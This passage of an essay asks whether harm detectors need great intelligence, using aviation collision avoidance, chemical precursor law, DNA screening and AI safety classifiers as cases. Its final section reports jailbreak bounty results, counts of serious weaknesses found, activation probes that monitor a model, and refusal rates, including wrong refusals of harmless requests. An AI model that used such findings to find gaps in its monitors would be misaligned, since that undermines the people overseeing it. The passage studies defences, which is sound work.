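The guarantee no longer holds when the network runs in a loop, as it does in AI agents working through a long task. The loop might never end, and the judge has approved only individual outputs, not their combined effect. A fixed limit on the number of steps ensures that the loop ends, but Melo and colleagues stress that halting only makes it possible in principle to determine whether a system is safe, and does not make the system safe. They also consider defining the judge the main practical difficulty. An overseer that used this filter on chemical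 orders would still need a judge that could recognise a dangerous order.

A limit on time has a similar effect. Nobody can decide in general whether HaltHarm will ever hurt anyone, but a computer can check whether it will do so in the next 24 hours by running T for as many steps as HaltHarm could complete in that time and seeing whether T stops. A computer ten times faster than HaltHarm's would have the answer in 2.4 hours. But this works only if the overseer knows the input. If the outcome also depends on 100 unknown yes-or-no facts about the world, there are 2¹⁰⁰ cases to run.

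Alfonseca and colleagues reply that restrictions like these would defeat the purpose of a superintelligence, because people would want it to work on problems such as epidemics and poverty, with the whole state of the world as its input. That is a fair point about superintelligence. People also take the whole world as input, and nobody can redesign them to be easier to check. But designers can restrict what a machine lets people do, for example by building a medicine cabinet that releases at most one dose an hour.

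### Proofs about real software

A proof can cover a huge number of cases without checking them one at a time. Formal verification uses this to prove mathematically that a program meets a stated requirement. It has historically taken years of expert effort, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, announced that the AI model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds software unusual inputs to see whether it crashes, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

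The researchers turned these existing tests into formal statements, and Claude then proved that the tested programs would not crash on any input up to 64 MB. The number of possible inputs of that size is more than 150 million digits long, whereas the earlier example had only 10 trillion sequences of human actions. According to OpenNET's Russian-language report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs run to about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions. It also reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that the original tests had missed, including one in the widely used library libexpat that let certain inputs overflow the memory set aside for them.

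Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that AI is well suited to writing proofs because a small, separate program checks each one and rejects any that are invalid. So nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning to accept the proofs. The checker can be far less capable than the system that found the proof.

In 2021 Alfonseca and colleagues could fairly describe formal verification as limited to highly restricted programs, such as those for scheduling trains. By late 2026 it covered a good deal of ordinary software. A week after Anthropic's announcement, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof about the complete run of a program on x86 processors. The x86 design is harder to model than the RISC-V design in Anthropic's work, but far more computers use it.

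The proved properties remain narrow. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the guarantees cover 239 specified entry points into the libraries and a mathematical model of a RISC-V computer running Linux. The proofs concern whether a program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) warn that a checked proof covers only its own model and specification, and that writing these has become the bottleneck now that AI can do much of the proving.

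An overseer of human actions would immediately face the problem of defining harm formally. A document reader that never crashes will still reliably display a bomb-making manual. "Never crashes" has a precise definition, but defining "never contributes to an attack" would require a formal model of the people using it and everything they might do next.

### The same limit for a superintelligence

The difficulty of the harming problem does not support the full-foresight claim, because the theorem applies to every procedure that a computer can carry out, and a superintelligent AI would also be a computer. Fox argues that no machine, however intelligent, could compute more than a Turing machine, the simple idealised computer that Turing used in his proof. Any machine has to obey the laws of physics, and no known physics would let it exceed that limit. Nobody can prove that the limit will always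 hold, but an argument for superintelligent overseers can hardly depend on its being broken. According to Fox, a more intelligent machine might instead solve the solvable problems more efficiently.

The theorem implies that simple and superintelligent detectors must both sometimes be wrong, so it can't rule out one without the other. If some errors are acceptable, it rules out neither, and the case for greater intelligence depends on how many errors that intelligence would prevent. At the chemical plant, a superintelligent checker might clear most of the 40 harmless programs that the simple checker still blocks, but it could not catch any more harmful ones, because the simple checker already stops all 10.

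Putting a superintelligence in charge would also create a new program to check. Alfonseca and colleagues asked whether people could verify that a superintelligence was harmless before letting it act on the world. Anyone who appointed one as an overseer would have to answer the same question about the overseer, which would be much harder to inspect than a rule about a valve.

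## When can a rule take the place of prediction?

The checker at the chemical plant could be simple because engineers already knew that toxic gas could escape only through one valve. They predicted the danger when they designed the checker, so it only had to look for one command. Many safety rules are made in a similar way. Someone studies how a harm comes about and writes down a condition that tends to precede it. An overseer can then check for that condition without knowing why it matters.

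A rule moves the work of foresight from the moment of action to the drafting stage, where it is much easier. Drafters can take years, ask experts and study past disasters, while an overseer may have seconds to judge a stranger. Drafters still need foresight, but only enough to see that one condition tends to precede one harm, and people of ordinary intelligence have managed that many times.

### Rules and standards

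A speed limit of 30 miles an hour is a rule, in legal terms. A law against driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard, because drivers can't be sure what it forbids until a court decides. According to Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, the difference is that lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while courts give a standard much of its content afterwards.

Rules usually cost more to write, because someone has to settle the details in advance. Standards cost more to apply, because someone has to think about each case. A rule is therefore the better bargain when the same situation comes up often. If n cases arise, the rule is cheaper overall when

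n > D / (j − c)

where D is the extra cost of drafting the rule, j is the cost of judging one case under the standard, and c is the cost of checking one case against the rule. Suppose that setting a limit for one chemical takes 5,000 hours more than telling shops to sell it responsibly. If judging a sale properly takes half an hour and reading a label takes 30 seconds, the rule saves work after about 10,200 sales.

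Kaplow adds that people are more likely to follow a rule because they can easily find out what it requires. This also helps an overseer, since lawful customers who know the limit will rarely ask for more, and the shop therefore turns away fewer harmless people.

An overseer has to apply a standard before the harm, with less time than a lawmaker and less information than a judge, who knows what happened. The European Union's law on explosives precursors uses both rules and standards. Its concentration limits are rules. Its duty to report suspicious transactions is a standard, because the law defines these as sales where there are "reasonable grounds" for suspicion after taking account of all relevant factors, and a clerk needs judgement to apply that definition.

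### Offences of preparation and possession

Criminal law faces the same problem of when to step in. According to the official notes to the UK's *Terrorism Act 2006*, the existing law on attempts covered only acts that were "more than merely preparatory", and the law on conspiracy required an agreement to commit an offence. Both also required a specific offence. Someone who worked alone and had not yet chosen a target could fall outside both.

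Section 5 of the *Terrorism Act 2006* closed this gap by making it a crime to engage in "any conduct in preparation" for terrorism, intending to commit it or to help someone else commit it. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment. The person need not have a particular attack in mind, so police can make an arrest without first predicting where, when or how an attack would happen.

This offence is still very different from rule-based oversight, however. "Any conduct" could include buying a bus ticket, so whether it is criminal depends almost entirely on the person's intention, which police and prosecutors have to infer from messages, purchases and other evidence. Lawmakers removed the need to predict what the person will do, but courts have to judge the person's state of mind at the time, which is also hard. They do this with ordinary human intelligence, but only after an investigation and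 for a few suspects. An overseer that watched millions of people would have to do it much faster and with much less evidence. The Crown Prosecution Service, which prosecutes criminal cases in England and Wales, also lists the offence of possessing an article for terrorist purposes. For that offence too, someone has to establish the purpose, even if the article is easy to see.

The law on precursors mostly applies regardless of purpose. Under Article 5 of the European Union's regulation, members of the general public may not buy, possess or use restricted precursors, so someone who plans no harm can still break the rule. Lawmakers can justify such a blunt rule only if few people have a good reason to want the chemical. For four chlorates and perchlorates, the European Union found no legitimate use by the public above the limits and ended licensing. It allows licences for a few other substances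 up to a second, higher limit, above which it judged that the risk of bomb-making outweighed the negligible lawful use.

These rules have a mixed record. An earlier version, from 2013, let each country decide whether to issue licences or keep a register of buyers. By 2019 the European Union had concluded that the law had reduced the threat but had not adequately prevented criminals from getting precursors. Besides the attacks in Paris, Brussels and Manchester, the European Commission lists attacks with homemade explosives at Parsons Green in London in 2017 and in Lyon in 2019. All of these happened under the earlier law, so it failed to stop some attackers. Nobody knows how many others gave up because they could not get the ingredients.

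### Collision avoidance in aircraft

Airliners carry an overseer that works mainly by rules. TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, sends radio queries to nearby aircraft. Each aircraft's transponder, a device that answers such queries automatically, replies. From the replies TCAS works out how far away the other aircraft is, how high it is and how quickly the gap is closing. It then estimates how long the two aircraft have before they are closest to each other. An introduction to the system hosted by SKYbrary, an online library of aviation safety material, gives the formula:

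time in seconds = distance in nautical miles ÷ closing speed in knots × 3,600

Two aircraft 7 nautical miles apart and closing at 1,000 knots are therefore about 25 seconds from meeting. TCAS compares this time with two thresholds. Crossing the first produces a warning that tells the pilots to look out for traffic, and crossing the second produces an instruction, such as to climb or descend. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, gives these thresholds in guidance from 2024:

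| Altitude of the aircraft carrying TCAS | Warning (seconds) | Instruction (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 500–1,000 feet above ground | 20 | none |
| 1,000–2,350 feet above ground | 25 | 15 |
| 2,350–5,000 feet | 30 | 20 |
| 5,000–10,000 feet | 40 | 25 |
| 10,000–20,000 feet | 45 | 30 |
| Above 20,000 feet | 48 | 35 |

At cruising altitude, two aircraft closing at 1,000 knots would reach the warning threshold when they were 13.3 nautical miles apart and the instruction threshold at 9.7 miles. At 7 miles, the pilots would have had their instruction for about 10 seconds. TCAS also checks altitude, so it gives no alert if one aircraft will pass well above the other. The thresholds are a compromise, since longer ones would protect more airspace but could produce more unnecessary alerts.

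To choose an instruction, TCAS next projects where the aircraft would be if the pilot began to climb or descend after a five-second delay, and picks the direction that leaves the larger vertical gap. Then it picks the gentlest manoeuvre that gives enough separation. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the required gap is 400 feet and a descent of 1,500 feet per minute is enough. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two systems exchange messages so that one aircraft doesn't climb into the other.

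TCAS has no information about what the pilots intend, so it works the same way whether the other pilot is lost, distracted or following a controller's mistaken order. It forecasts only by extending each aircraft's path in a straight line for less than a minute.

This simple forecast can miss the danger when two aircraft are near each other but closing slowly. If they are one nautical mile apart and closing at 20 knots, the formula gives 180 seconds, far above any threshold, though a small turn could bring them together much sooner. The designers therefore added a minimum distance. Above 20,000 feet, an aircraft at a similar altitude that comes within 1.1 nautical miles can trigger an instruction even if the closing speed is very low.

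Katz and colleagues report that, in simulations, TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it, and by about 62 if both have it and their pilots follow the instructions. The actual rate of mid-air collisions involving jet airliners has fallen nearly a hundredfold since 1970, to about one per 650 million flight hours, though better radar, air traffic control and training also contributed.

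TCAS depends on the cooperation of the people it protects. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after the pilots of one followed an air traffic controller's instruction that contradicted TCAS. The system also can't protect against an aircraft with its transponder switched off. Regulators can require transponders, and pilots have good reason to leave them on because they want to avoid collisions too. But someone who wanted to cause a collision could switch the transponder off, and a bomb-maker likewise has reason to hide a purchase.

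### Forecasting before take-off

ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, does most of its forecasting before the aircraft leaves the ground. Engineers compute a table that gives the expected cost of each possible instruction in each possible situation. For instructions to climb or descend, a situation consists of only five quantities: the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the previous instruction, and the time left until the aircraft are too close horizontally. A collision has a very high cost and an unnecessary instruction a small one. The calculation starts at the moment of a possible collision and works backwards:

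cost(s, a) = immediate cost(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × lowest cost in s′

Here s is the present situation, a is the instruction, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that situation s′ comes next. The sum is over all situations that could follow.

Suppose the system assigns a penalty of 10,000 to a collision and 10 to an instruction. In one encounter, the chance of a collision is 0.05% if the system stays silent and 0.01% if it tells the pilot to climb. The expected penalty is 5 for silence and 11 for the instruction, so the system stays silent. In another encounter, the chances are 1% and 0.1%. The expected penalty is then 100 for silence and 20 for the instruction, so the system tells the pilot to climb.

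In flight, the computer looks up these costs and picks the instruction with the lowest one. Because its sensors are imperfect, it averages the costs over several possible positions for the other aircraft. The table can produce behaviour that looks thoughtful. For example, if another aircraft is at almost the same altitude but still some way off, the system may wait until it is clearer whether that aircraft will pass above or below. The engineers had already calculated that waiting was better in such cases, so the cockpit computer does not have to work it out.

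The FAA reports that ACAS Xa, the version for large aircraft, issues fewer instructions than TCAS while giving equivalent protection. A 2025 European Union regulation accepts it as an alternative to the latest version of TCAS on larger turbine-powered aeroplanes. Better forecasting by the designers therefore reduced false alarms without needing a superhumanly intelligent overseer on board. But the method works because a few numbers describe an encounter between aircraft well, and no one has a comparable list of numbers for what a customer might do with a chemical.

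### A planner with a list of forbidden changes

Rules can also limit what a software agent does to the world. The planner that Weld and Etzioni proposed in 1994 has no general idea of harm. Its users give it conditions that it must not disturb, and before adding an action to its plan it checks the action's known effects against them. In symbols, a plan respects the constraint "dont-disturb C" if

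whenever C holds in W₀, C also holds in W₁, W₂, …, Wₙ

where W₀ is the world at the start and Wₙ is the world after the nth action. If C was already false at the start, the agent has no duty to put it right. This makes the constraint much less demanding than Asimov's ban on harm through inaction.

Suppose a user asks the agent to free up disk space but forbids it to delete any file that has no backup on tape. If the agent considers deleting a research paper that isn't on tape, it can back the paper up first or look for another way to free up space. In other cases, it may be able to prevent the harmful effect by changing the circumstances in which it acts, or it may find that the effect was already true and nothing would change. If every way of freeing the space breaks the constraint, the agent refuses the request.

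A weaker constraint, "restore", lets the agent disturb a condition temporarily if it undoes the change at the end. For example, an agent might decompress old mail files to search them and then compress them again. The user's request takes priority over "restore" if the two conflict, but not over "dont-disturb".

The checks take little computation because the agent compares only listed effects with listed constraints. Checking an action with five simple effects against four simple constraints takes 20 comparisons. Weld and Etzioni considered asking the agent to prove that each action was harmless, but rejected this as computationally intractable. They also considered giving the agent a numerical measure of how good each outcome was, but in the worst case it would then have to examine every possible plan to find the best.

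Their planner, though, assumes that the agent has complete and correct information, that nothing changes except through the agent's own actions, and that each action has predictable effects, all listed in the action's description. If a description were incomplete, the planner would fail as Dennett's first robot did.

Weld and Etzioni discuss extending the constraints to other people, so that the agent would try to stop a particular user, or everyone, from disturbing a protected condition. They point out that the agent has no representation of what these people are trying to do. It might tidy away papers that someone is still using, because it cannot tell when the person has finished. An agent can list the effects of its own commands much more easily than the effects of whatever a person might do next.

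### When a rule is enough

Rules work well against mid-air collisions, less well against homemade bombs and badly against many ordinary crimes. Five conditions explain most of the difference. People must know the type of harm in advance. The harm must have a precursor that is hard to avoid and that the overseer can observe. The precursor's harmless uses must be few or easy to license. The overseer must also have enough time to act after noticing the precursor.

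| Condition | Mid-air collision | Homemade explosives | Attack with a kitchen knife |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known harm class | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Precursor that is hard to avoid | Yes, the aircraft must come close | Partly, since substitutes exist | Yes, a knife |
| Observable precursor | Yes, with transponders on | Often, at the point of sale | Seldom, since most homes have one |
| Few or licensable harmless uses | Mostly | Mostly, above the limits | No |
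| Time to act | Usually 15 to 35 seconds | Often days or longer | Often only seconds |

Failing one condition can make a rule useless. If one knife owner in a million plans an attack, a rule that flags every knife owner will catch every plotter who owns a knife, but 999,999 of every million flags will be wrong. A classifier that also used other evidence might do better, depending on its error rates.

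Governments can sometimes create the conditions that a rule needs. Aviation authorities made aircraft easier to observe by requiring transponders that report altitude. The European Union suggests that shops could use barcodes to flag products that contain explosives precursors, so that staff know what they are selling. Licences distinguish many lawful users from everyone else. With measures like these in place, an overseer needs much less intelligence than one that must work everything out for itself.

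### Rules that catch too much or too little

Even a good rule stops some harmless people and misses some dangerous ones. A concentration limit on chemicals stops a hobbyist with a harmless project but may not stop a plotter who runs a real business, since professional users can still buy restricted chemicals. Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, treats how detailed a law is as a separate choice from whether lawmakers supply the detail beforehand or courts supply it afterwards. Lawmakers could therefore reduce both kinds of error by adding exceptions and conditions to a rule, but this would make it harder to write and to follow.

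A rule's wording can also leave it unclear which cases the rule covers. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. It plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Hart called this uncertainty at the edges of general rules "open texture". In *The Concept of Law* (1961) he argued that lawmakers could settle every case in advance only if the world had a limited number of features and they knew every way these could combine.

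Hart's argument resembles the full-foresight claim, applied to the people who write rules, but he still thought rules were useful. The park rule settles most cases, and officials can use judgement for the rest. An overseer could similarly block clear cases and refer doubtful ones to a person.

More intelligence would solve only part of this problem. A superintelligence might foresee more of the cases that will arise under a rule, but Hart also noted that lawmakers' aims are unsettled. Until somebody asks about the toy car, the park authorities may not have decided whether they care more about quiet or about children's fun. An overseer couldn't work out which the authorities ought to prefer by predicting the toy car's movements.

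A rule stated in seconds and feet leaves much less doubt about which cases it covers than a rule against "harm" does. In Robohub's *Asimov's laws of robotics are not the moral guidelines* (2017), the philosopher Tom Sorell considers a robot that looks after an elderly person who wants to take a steep walk. Preventing the walk avoids a fall but takes away the independence that the robot may be there to support. Sorell thinks the robot should respect a competent adult's choice if it risks only minor injury. A designer could write a precise rule about slopes instead, but it would stop some people who can walk on steep slopes safely.

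### New harms and permitted steps

Rules usually improve after something goes wrong. The United States required collision avoidance systems on large aircraft after mid-air collisions over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos, California, in 1986. A worldwide requirement followed another collision in 1996. Learning this way is bearable when each failure is limited, but it would be disastrous for a harm that could kill millions of people the first time it happens.

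Rules can also become outdated even when the harm stays the same. The designers of TCAS made assumptions about air traffic that suited the 1990s, and as traffic grew the system began to produce too many nuisance alerts. Changing it was difficult because, as Katz and colleagues explain, a small change to its many if-then rules could affect collision risk in ways that were hard to predict. For explosives, European Union countries can sometimes restrict a substance before the EU lists it, but someone must first notice the new danger.

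The hardest plans for a rule to catch are those in which every step is permitted and only the combination is dangerous. If a rulebook permits 1,000 kinds of action, there are 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three, too many for anyone to write a separate rule for each.

A better approach is to write a rule about the result of the steps. Weld and Etzioni's constraint does this by having the planner check the state of the world after every action. The planner would refuse whichever step completed the forbidden combination, even if it had allowed all the earlier ones. To apply this to people, an overseer would have to combine their separate actions in one record, which may mean watching a great many innocent people. The European Union does not require this of online marketplaces, stating that their duties should not amount to general monitoring. The refusal might also come very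 late, when only one step remains.

A rule about results will not catch a result that its writers never thought of. To catch it, the overseer would have to predict where the steps were leading.

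## How well do detectors built for one kind of harm work?

Companies already run detectors that each look for one kind of harm, and some have published results. The tasks differ in how much judgement they require. Matching files against a list of known child abuse images requires none, automatic braking in cars and screening DNA orders require some, and deciding whether a chemistry question would help someone build a weapon requires a good deal.

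### Matching files against known images

Platforms find known child abuse images by comparing hashes. A hash is a short string of digits that a program computes from a file. When somebody uploads a picture, the platform computes its hash and looks for it on a list of hashes from images that people have already confirmed as abuse material. According to an earlier European Commission report, Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and X relied mostly on two hashing methods, MD5 and PhotoDNA, in 2021 and 2022.

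MD5 finds only exact copies, because any change to a file gives it a completely different hash. PhotoDNA gives similar pictures similar hashes, so a resized copy can still match. If a hash of this kind has 256 binary digits, the hashes of two unrelated pictures will differ in about 128 of them by chance. A program that accepts up to 31 differences will find many altered copies and seldom confuse unrelated pictures. Accepting more differences would find more copies but also flag more innocent pictures.

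Neither method has to identify what the picture shows, because a person has already looked at the original image, judged it and added it to the list.

New images need a different tool from known ones. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) describes how the company uses hash matching for known material and a separate classifier from Thorn, a child-protection organisation, for material that may be new. Human experts review what the classifiers flag. OpenAI's guide for developers, *Build with child safety in mind*, also lists a Google classifier that ranks images by how urgently a person should look at them.

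According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page, the company sent 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for tips about child sexual exploitation, between January and June 2026. That was 69% more than the 75,027 it sent in the same months of 2025. The total includes uploads of abusive material and requests for it, and does not separate known images from new ones. OpenAI may file several reports about one user or one image, and it counts follow-up reports too. The rise could reflect better detection, more users or more abuse.

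Calculating a detection rate from these counts requires knowing how much the tools missed. Testing is unusually hard here because US law bans the material itself. OpenAI notes that this makes it illegal to test AI models with abuse images, even simulated ones.

The rate of false alarms is also disputed. European Union law requires the European Commission to review error rates in this kind of scanning. Patrick Breyer's *Chat control evaluation report* criticises the Commission for conceding in its 2025 review that "available data are insufficient" to judge whether the scanning is proportionate, and for failing to link the scanning to convictions. Breyer campaigns against the scanning, but its supporters also need this data to show that it is proportionate.

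Matching misses every image that is not on the list, and it cannot check messages the platform cannot read. CP24's *EU renews online child sex abuse detection powers* (2026) reports that the European Union exempted encrypted messaging services when it renewed permission for platforms to scan users' chats in July 2026. Matching also detects a picture only after the abuse in it has happened, though it can still stop the picture from spreading and may lead police to an abuser.

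### Automatic emergency braking

A car with automatic emergency braking uses radar, cameras or both to measure the distance to the vehicle ahead and how fast the gap is closing. Like TCAS in aircraft, it makes one short forecast, which is whether the two will collide if nobody acts. If the closing speed is v and the brakes can slow the car at a rate a, the last moment to avoid a collision comes when

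time to collision = v ÷ 2a

At a closing speed of 50 km/h on a dry road, where a is about 8 metres per second squared, that is roughly 0.9 seconds before impact. At 100 km/h it is 1.7 seconds. A system that waits this long will seldom interrupt a driver who was about to brake, but it will brake too late to prevent a collision if the road is wet.

The best evidence comes from a partnership between carmakers and the US road safety regulator. The research organisation MITRE analyses the partnership's data. MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* (2025) describes how researchers combined manufacturers' records of the equipment on 98 million vehicles with police reports on 21.2 million crashes. Automotive Dive reports that the crashes happened in 16 states and that the analysis included about 2.1 million of them.

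MITRE found that vehicles with automatic braking had 49% fewer crashes in which they hit the vehicle in front. The reduction grew from 46% in older models to 52% in newer ones. MITRE's November 2025 follow-up, *Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, found up to 60% fewer rear-end crashes with injuries. MITRE says the systems worked best in cars from the 2021 to 2023 model years.

These are reductions in real crashes, which makes them more valuable than test-track results. But the 49% reduction doesn't show how many coming collisions the systems detected, because a system might recognise nearly all of them and still brake too late to prevent half. The researchers also had not yet established whether the brakes had activated in the crashes they studied, and people who buy cars with the feature may drive differently from people who don't. Crash records don't include the times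 a car braked unnecessarily, so they can't be used to calculate a false alarm rate.

The result for people outside cars is much weaker. MITRE reports that vehicles with a version of the system designed to recognise pedestrians had only 9% fewer frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other non-motorists. This is probably partly because people on foot are harder to predict. A car ahead usually keeps going in its lane, but someone at the kerb may step out or stay put, and a parked van may hide them until the last second.

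### Screening DNA orders

Laboratories can order custom-made DNA from commercial providers. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces efforts to prevent misuse to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. An industry consortium took up the problem in 2009. In 2010, the US health department issued guidance recommending that providers check who their customers are and look for "sequences of concern", meaning DNA that could help someone make a dangerous pathogen or toxin. The department widened its definition of such sequences in 2023, according to EBRC's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Ecosystem* (2025).

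Screening software compares each DNA order with databases of known sequences and flags close resemblances. This takes more judgement than matching a picture, because related organisms share much of their DNA and a harmless sequence may resemble one from a dangerous virus. When the software flags an order, the supplier usually questions the customer rather than refusing immediately.

The US standards agency NIST has tested providers every month since August 2025. NIST's *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences* describes a set of 1,000 sequences, of which 200 are dangerous, 200 harmless and 600 do not count towards the score. As of July 2026, the median provider's detection rate was 96.75% and the median accuracy was 97.88%. A provider with both median scores would flag about 193 of the 200 dangerous sequences and wrongly flag about two of the 200 harmless ones, a false alarm rate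 of 1%.

To pass, a provider needs a detection rate above 95% and an accuracy above 75%. It can reach that accuracy while wrongly flagging nearly half of the harmless sequences, so passing depends mainly on missing few dangerous ones. That makes sense if a false alarm leads only to an email or a phone call, but there could be many false alarms. Suppose one order in 10,000 contains a dangerous sequence. Among a million orders, the provider with median scores would correctly flag about 97 and wrongly flag about 10,000, so only about 1% of its flags would be right. Most of the 97 correctly flagged orders would also come from legitimate researchers.

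NIST is one of those legitimate customers. It ordered DNA containing fragments of mpox and smallpox virus for use in reference materials, then placed the same order with other providers to see how they would respond. Providers followed up on nine of the twelve orders before supplying the DNA. They processed the other three without questions. NIST says a provider may have recognised it as a legitimate customer, so these three were not necessarily screening failures.

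AI has made it harder to screen DNA orders for toxins by helping people design proteins that may work like a known toxin but have quite different sequences. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* found that some screening tools could not reliably detect such redesigns. Developers updated their tools during the project, after which the tools detected, on average, 97% of the redesigns that computer models rated most likely to work. Some of these may be harmless in practice. When NIST, Microsoft and the DNA provider Twist Bioscience made redesigned versions of safe proteins in a laboratory, they found that a structure that looked right on a computer did not guarantee that the protein worked.

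Gaps remain because some providers do not screen and no list of known sequences can cover every dangerous one. GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping* asks the United States to require what many of the largest providers already do voluntarily. In *Beyond Sequence Similarity*, Able, Alexanian and colleagues (2026) propose judging a sequence by what it would do instead of what it resembles. They point out that this would require agreed definitions of dangerous functions, better ways to evaluate screening tools and more laboratory data.

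### Keeping AI models from helping with weapons

Companies that run chatbots face a harder version of the problem, since a question about toxins may come from a student, a doctor or a poisoner. Anthropic uses separate classifiers to screen conversations. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) first wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the model may and may not help with. For example, the model may explain school chemistry but may not help someone purify a restricted chemical. A language model then wrote many examples of each kind. The researchers translated and reworded these to add variety, and trained the classifiers on the labelled examples. One classifier scores the model's answer as it appears and can stop it halfway through.

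The researchers offered up to $15,000 to people who could find a universal jailbreak for an early version of the classifiers. A universal jailbreak is a single method of prompting that makes a model answer most forbidden questions in some field. Participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none got answers to all ten test questions in even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. That version also refused too many harmless requests. A later version refused over 95% of attacks in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computing. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that participants in a bounty programme did find one universal jailbreak.

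The successor system costs far less to run. As a language model writes, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, which it uses to choose the next word. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, added a probe that reads these numbers and calculates

p(harmful) = σ(w·x + b)

Here x is the list of activations, w is a list of weights that the probe learned from labelled examples, b is a constant, and σ converts any number into a probability. If the probe's score is high enough, a larger classifier examines the conversation, and the system combines the two scores. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of conversations to the larger classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%, or 500 in a million. According to Anthropic, the system increases computation by about 1%.

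Testers found one serious weakness in the new system in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 attempts on the earlier type of system. Cunningham and colleagues define a serious weakness as an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The apparent improvement is large, but the new system's rate is based on a single weakness. If the new system were no better than the old one, testers would have expected to find about 3.7 weaknesses, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none.

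OpenAI uses a similar arrangement for GPT-6 Astra, the model it released in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes fast classifiers that pick out conversations about biology and chemistry, and a slower reasoning model that then decides which answers to block. OpenAI also trains the main model itself to refuse dangerous requests, and tested this separately from the classifiers:

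| Biology requests handled correctly | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe risk (answered safely) | 95.8% | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Dual use (answered safely) | 92.6% | 91.1% | 97.0% |
| Harmless (not wrongly refused) | 91.7% | 98.9% | 97.8% |

"Dual-use" information could serve both legitimate research and an attack. Astra is much safer than GPT-5.6 Sol on dangerous requests but refuses about twice as many harmless ones.

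An outside test gave lower scores. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, found that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%. The two organisations used different questions and may differ on what help is dangerous. SecureBio had also noted in its earlier assessment that the answers a model does give can vary a lot in risk. The 99.8% and 82.9% detection rates therefore both depend partly on each organisation's judgement of what is dangerous.

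These classifiers assess only the conversation, so they cannot tell a vaccine researcher's purpose from a plotter's if both type the same question. OpenAI deals with some of these cases by giving vetted organisations wider access, much as governments do with explosives precursors.

### Intelligence, definitions and data

| Detector | What it judges | Main result | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
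| Image matching | Whether a file matches a list | No reliable detection rate | Disputed |
| Emergency braking | Whether a collision is seconds away | 49% fewer front-to-rear crashes, 9% fewer with non-motorists | Absent from crash records |
| DNA screening | Whether a sequence resembles a dangerous one | Median detection rate of 96.75% in tests | About 1% for a provider with median scores |
| Anthropic's classifiers | Whether a conversation would help make a weapon | Over 95% of test attacks refused (2025), one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts (2026) | 0.38% (2025), at most 0.05% of traffic (2026) |

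None of these detectors has superhuman intelligence, and image matching has no intelligence. Their scores are a poor way to rank them, because preventing half of all real crashes may be a greater achievement than recognising 97% of the sequences in a test. Comparisons within one system are more informative.

Astra failed on 3% of dual-use biology requests but only 0.2% of severe ones, though its general intelligence was the same for both. Severe requests are easier to define, and OpenAI may also have trained the model harder on them. Although newer, GPT-5.6 Sol was slightly less safe than GPT-5.5 on both kinds of request. OpenAI attributes Astra's improvement to new training against jailbreaks.

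The probe is even stronger evidence that a detector can be simple. In a worked example by Cunningham and colleagues, a probe needs about 377,000 calculations for each word or part of a word, while even a small language model needs about 8 billion. On some 7,000 test attacks, their probe did better than the smaller of two separate classifiers and almost as well as the larger one, though it flagged more harmless science questions. It used only a quarter of the labelled training data, and adding more did not help.

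But the probe gets much of its ability from the model it monitors. Its input is Claude's activations, which already represent what the conversation is about. If Claude had no knowledge of chemistry, the probe would have little to detect. A capable language model also generated the training examples. The weapons classifiers therefore depend on a good deal of intelligence, mostly in the model they protect and in the preparation of their data. This supports the view that oversight needs intelligence, though Claude was far from superhuman when Anthropic built these systems.

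Besides a clear definition and plenty of data, a detector needs to detect the danger while there is still time to act. Automatic braking prevents far fewer collisions with pedestrians than with cars, although both are equally easy to define and police record huge numbers of each. In DNA screening, by contrast, providers have the whole sequence and plenty of time, but nobody has yet agreed on a list of dangerous functions or tested enough proteins to label them.

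### Blocked attempts and prevented attacks

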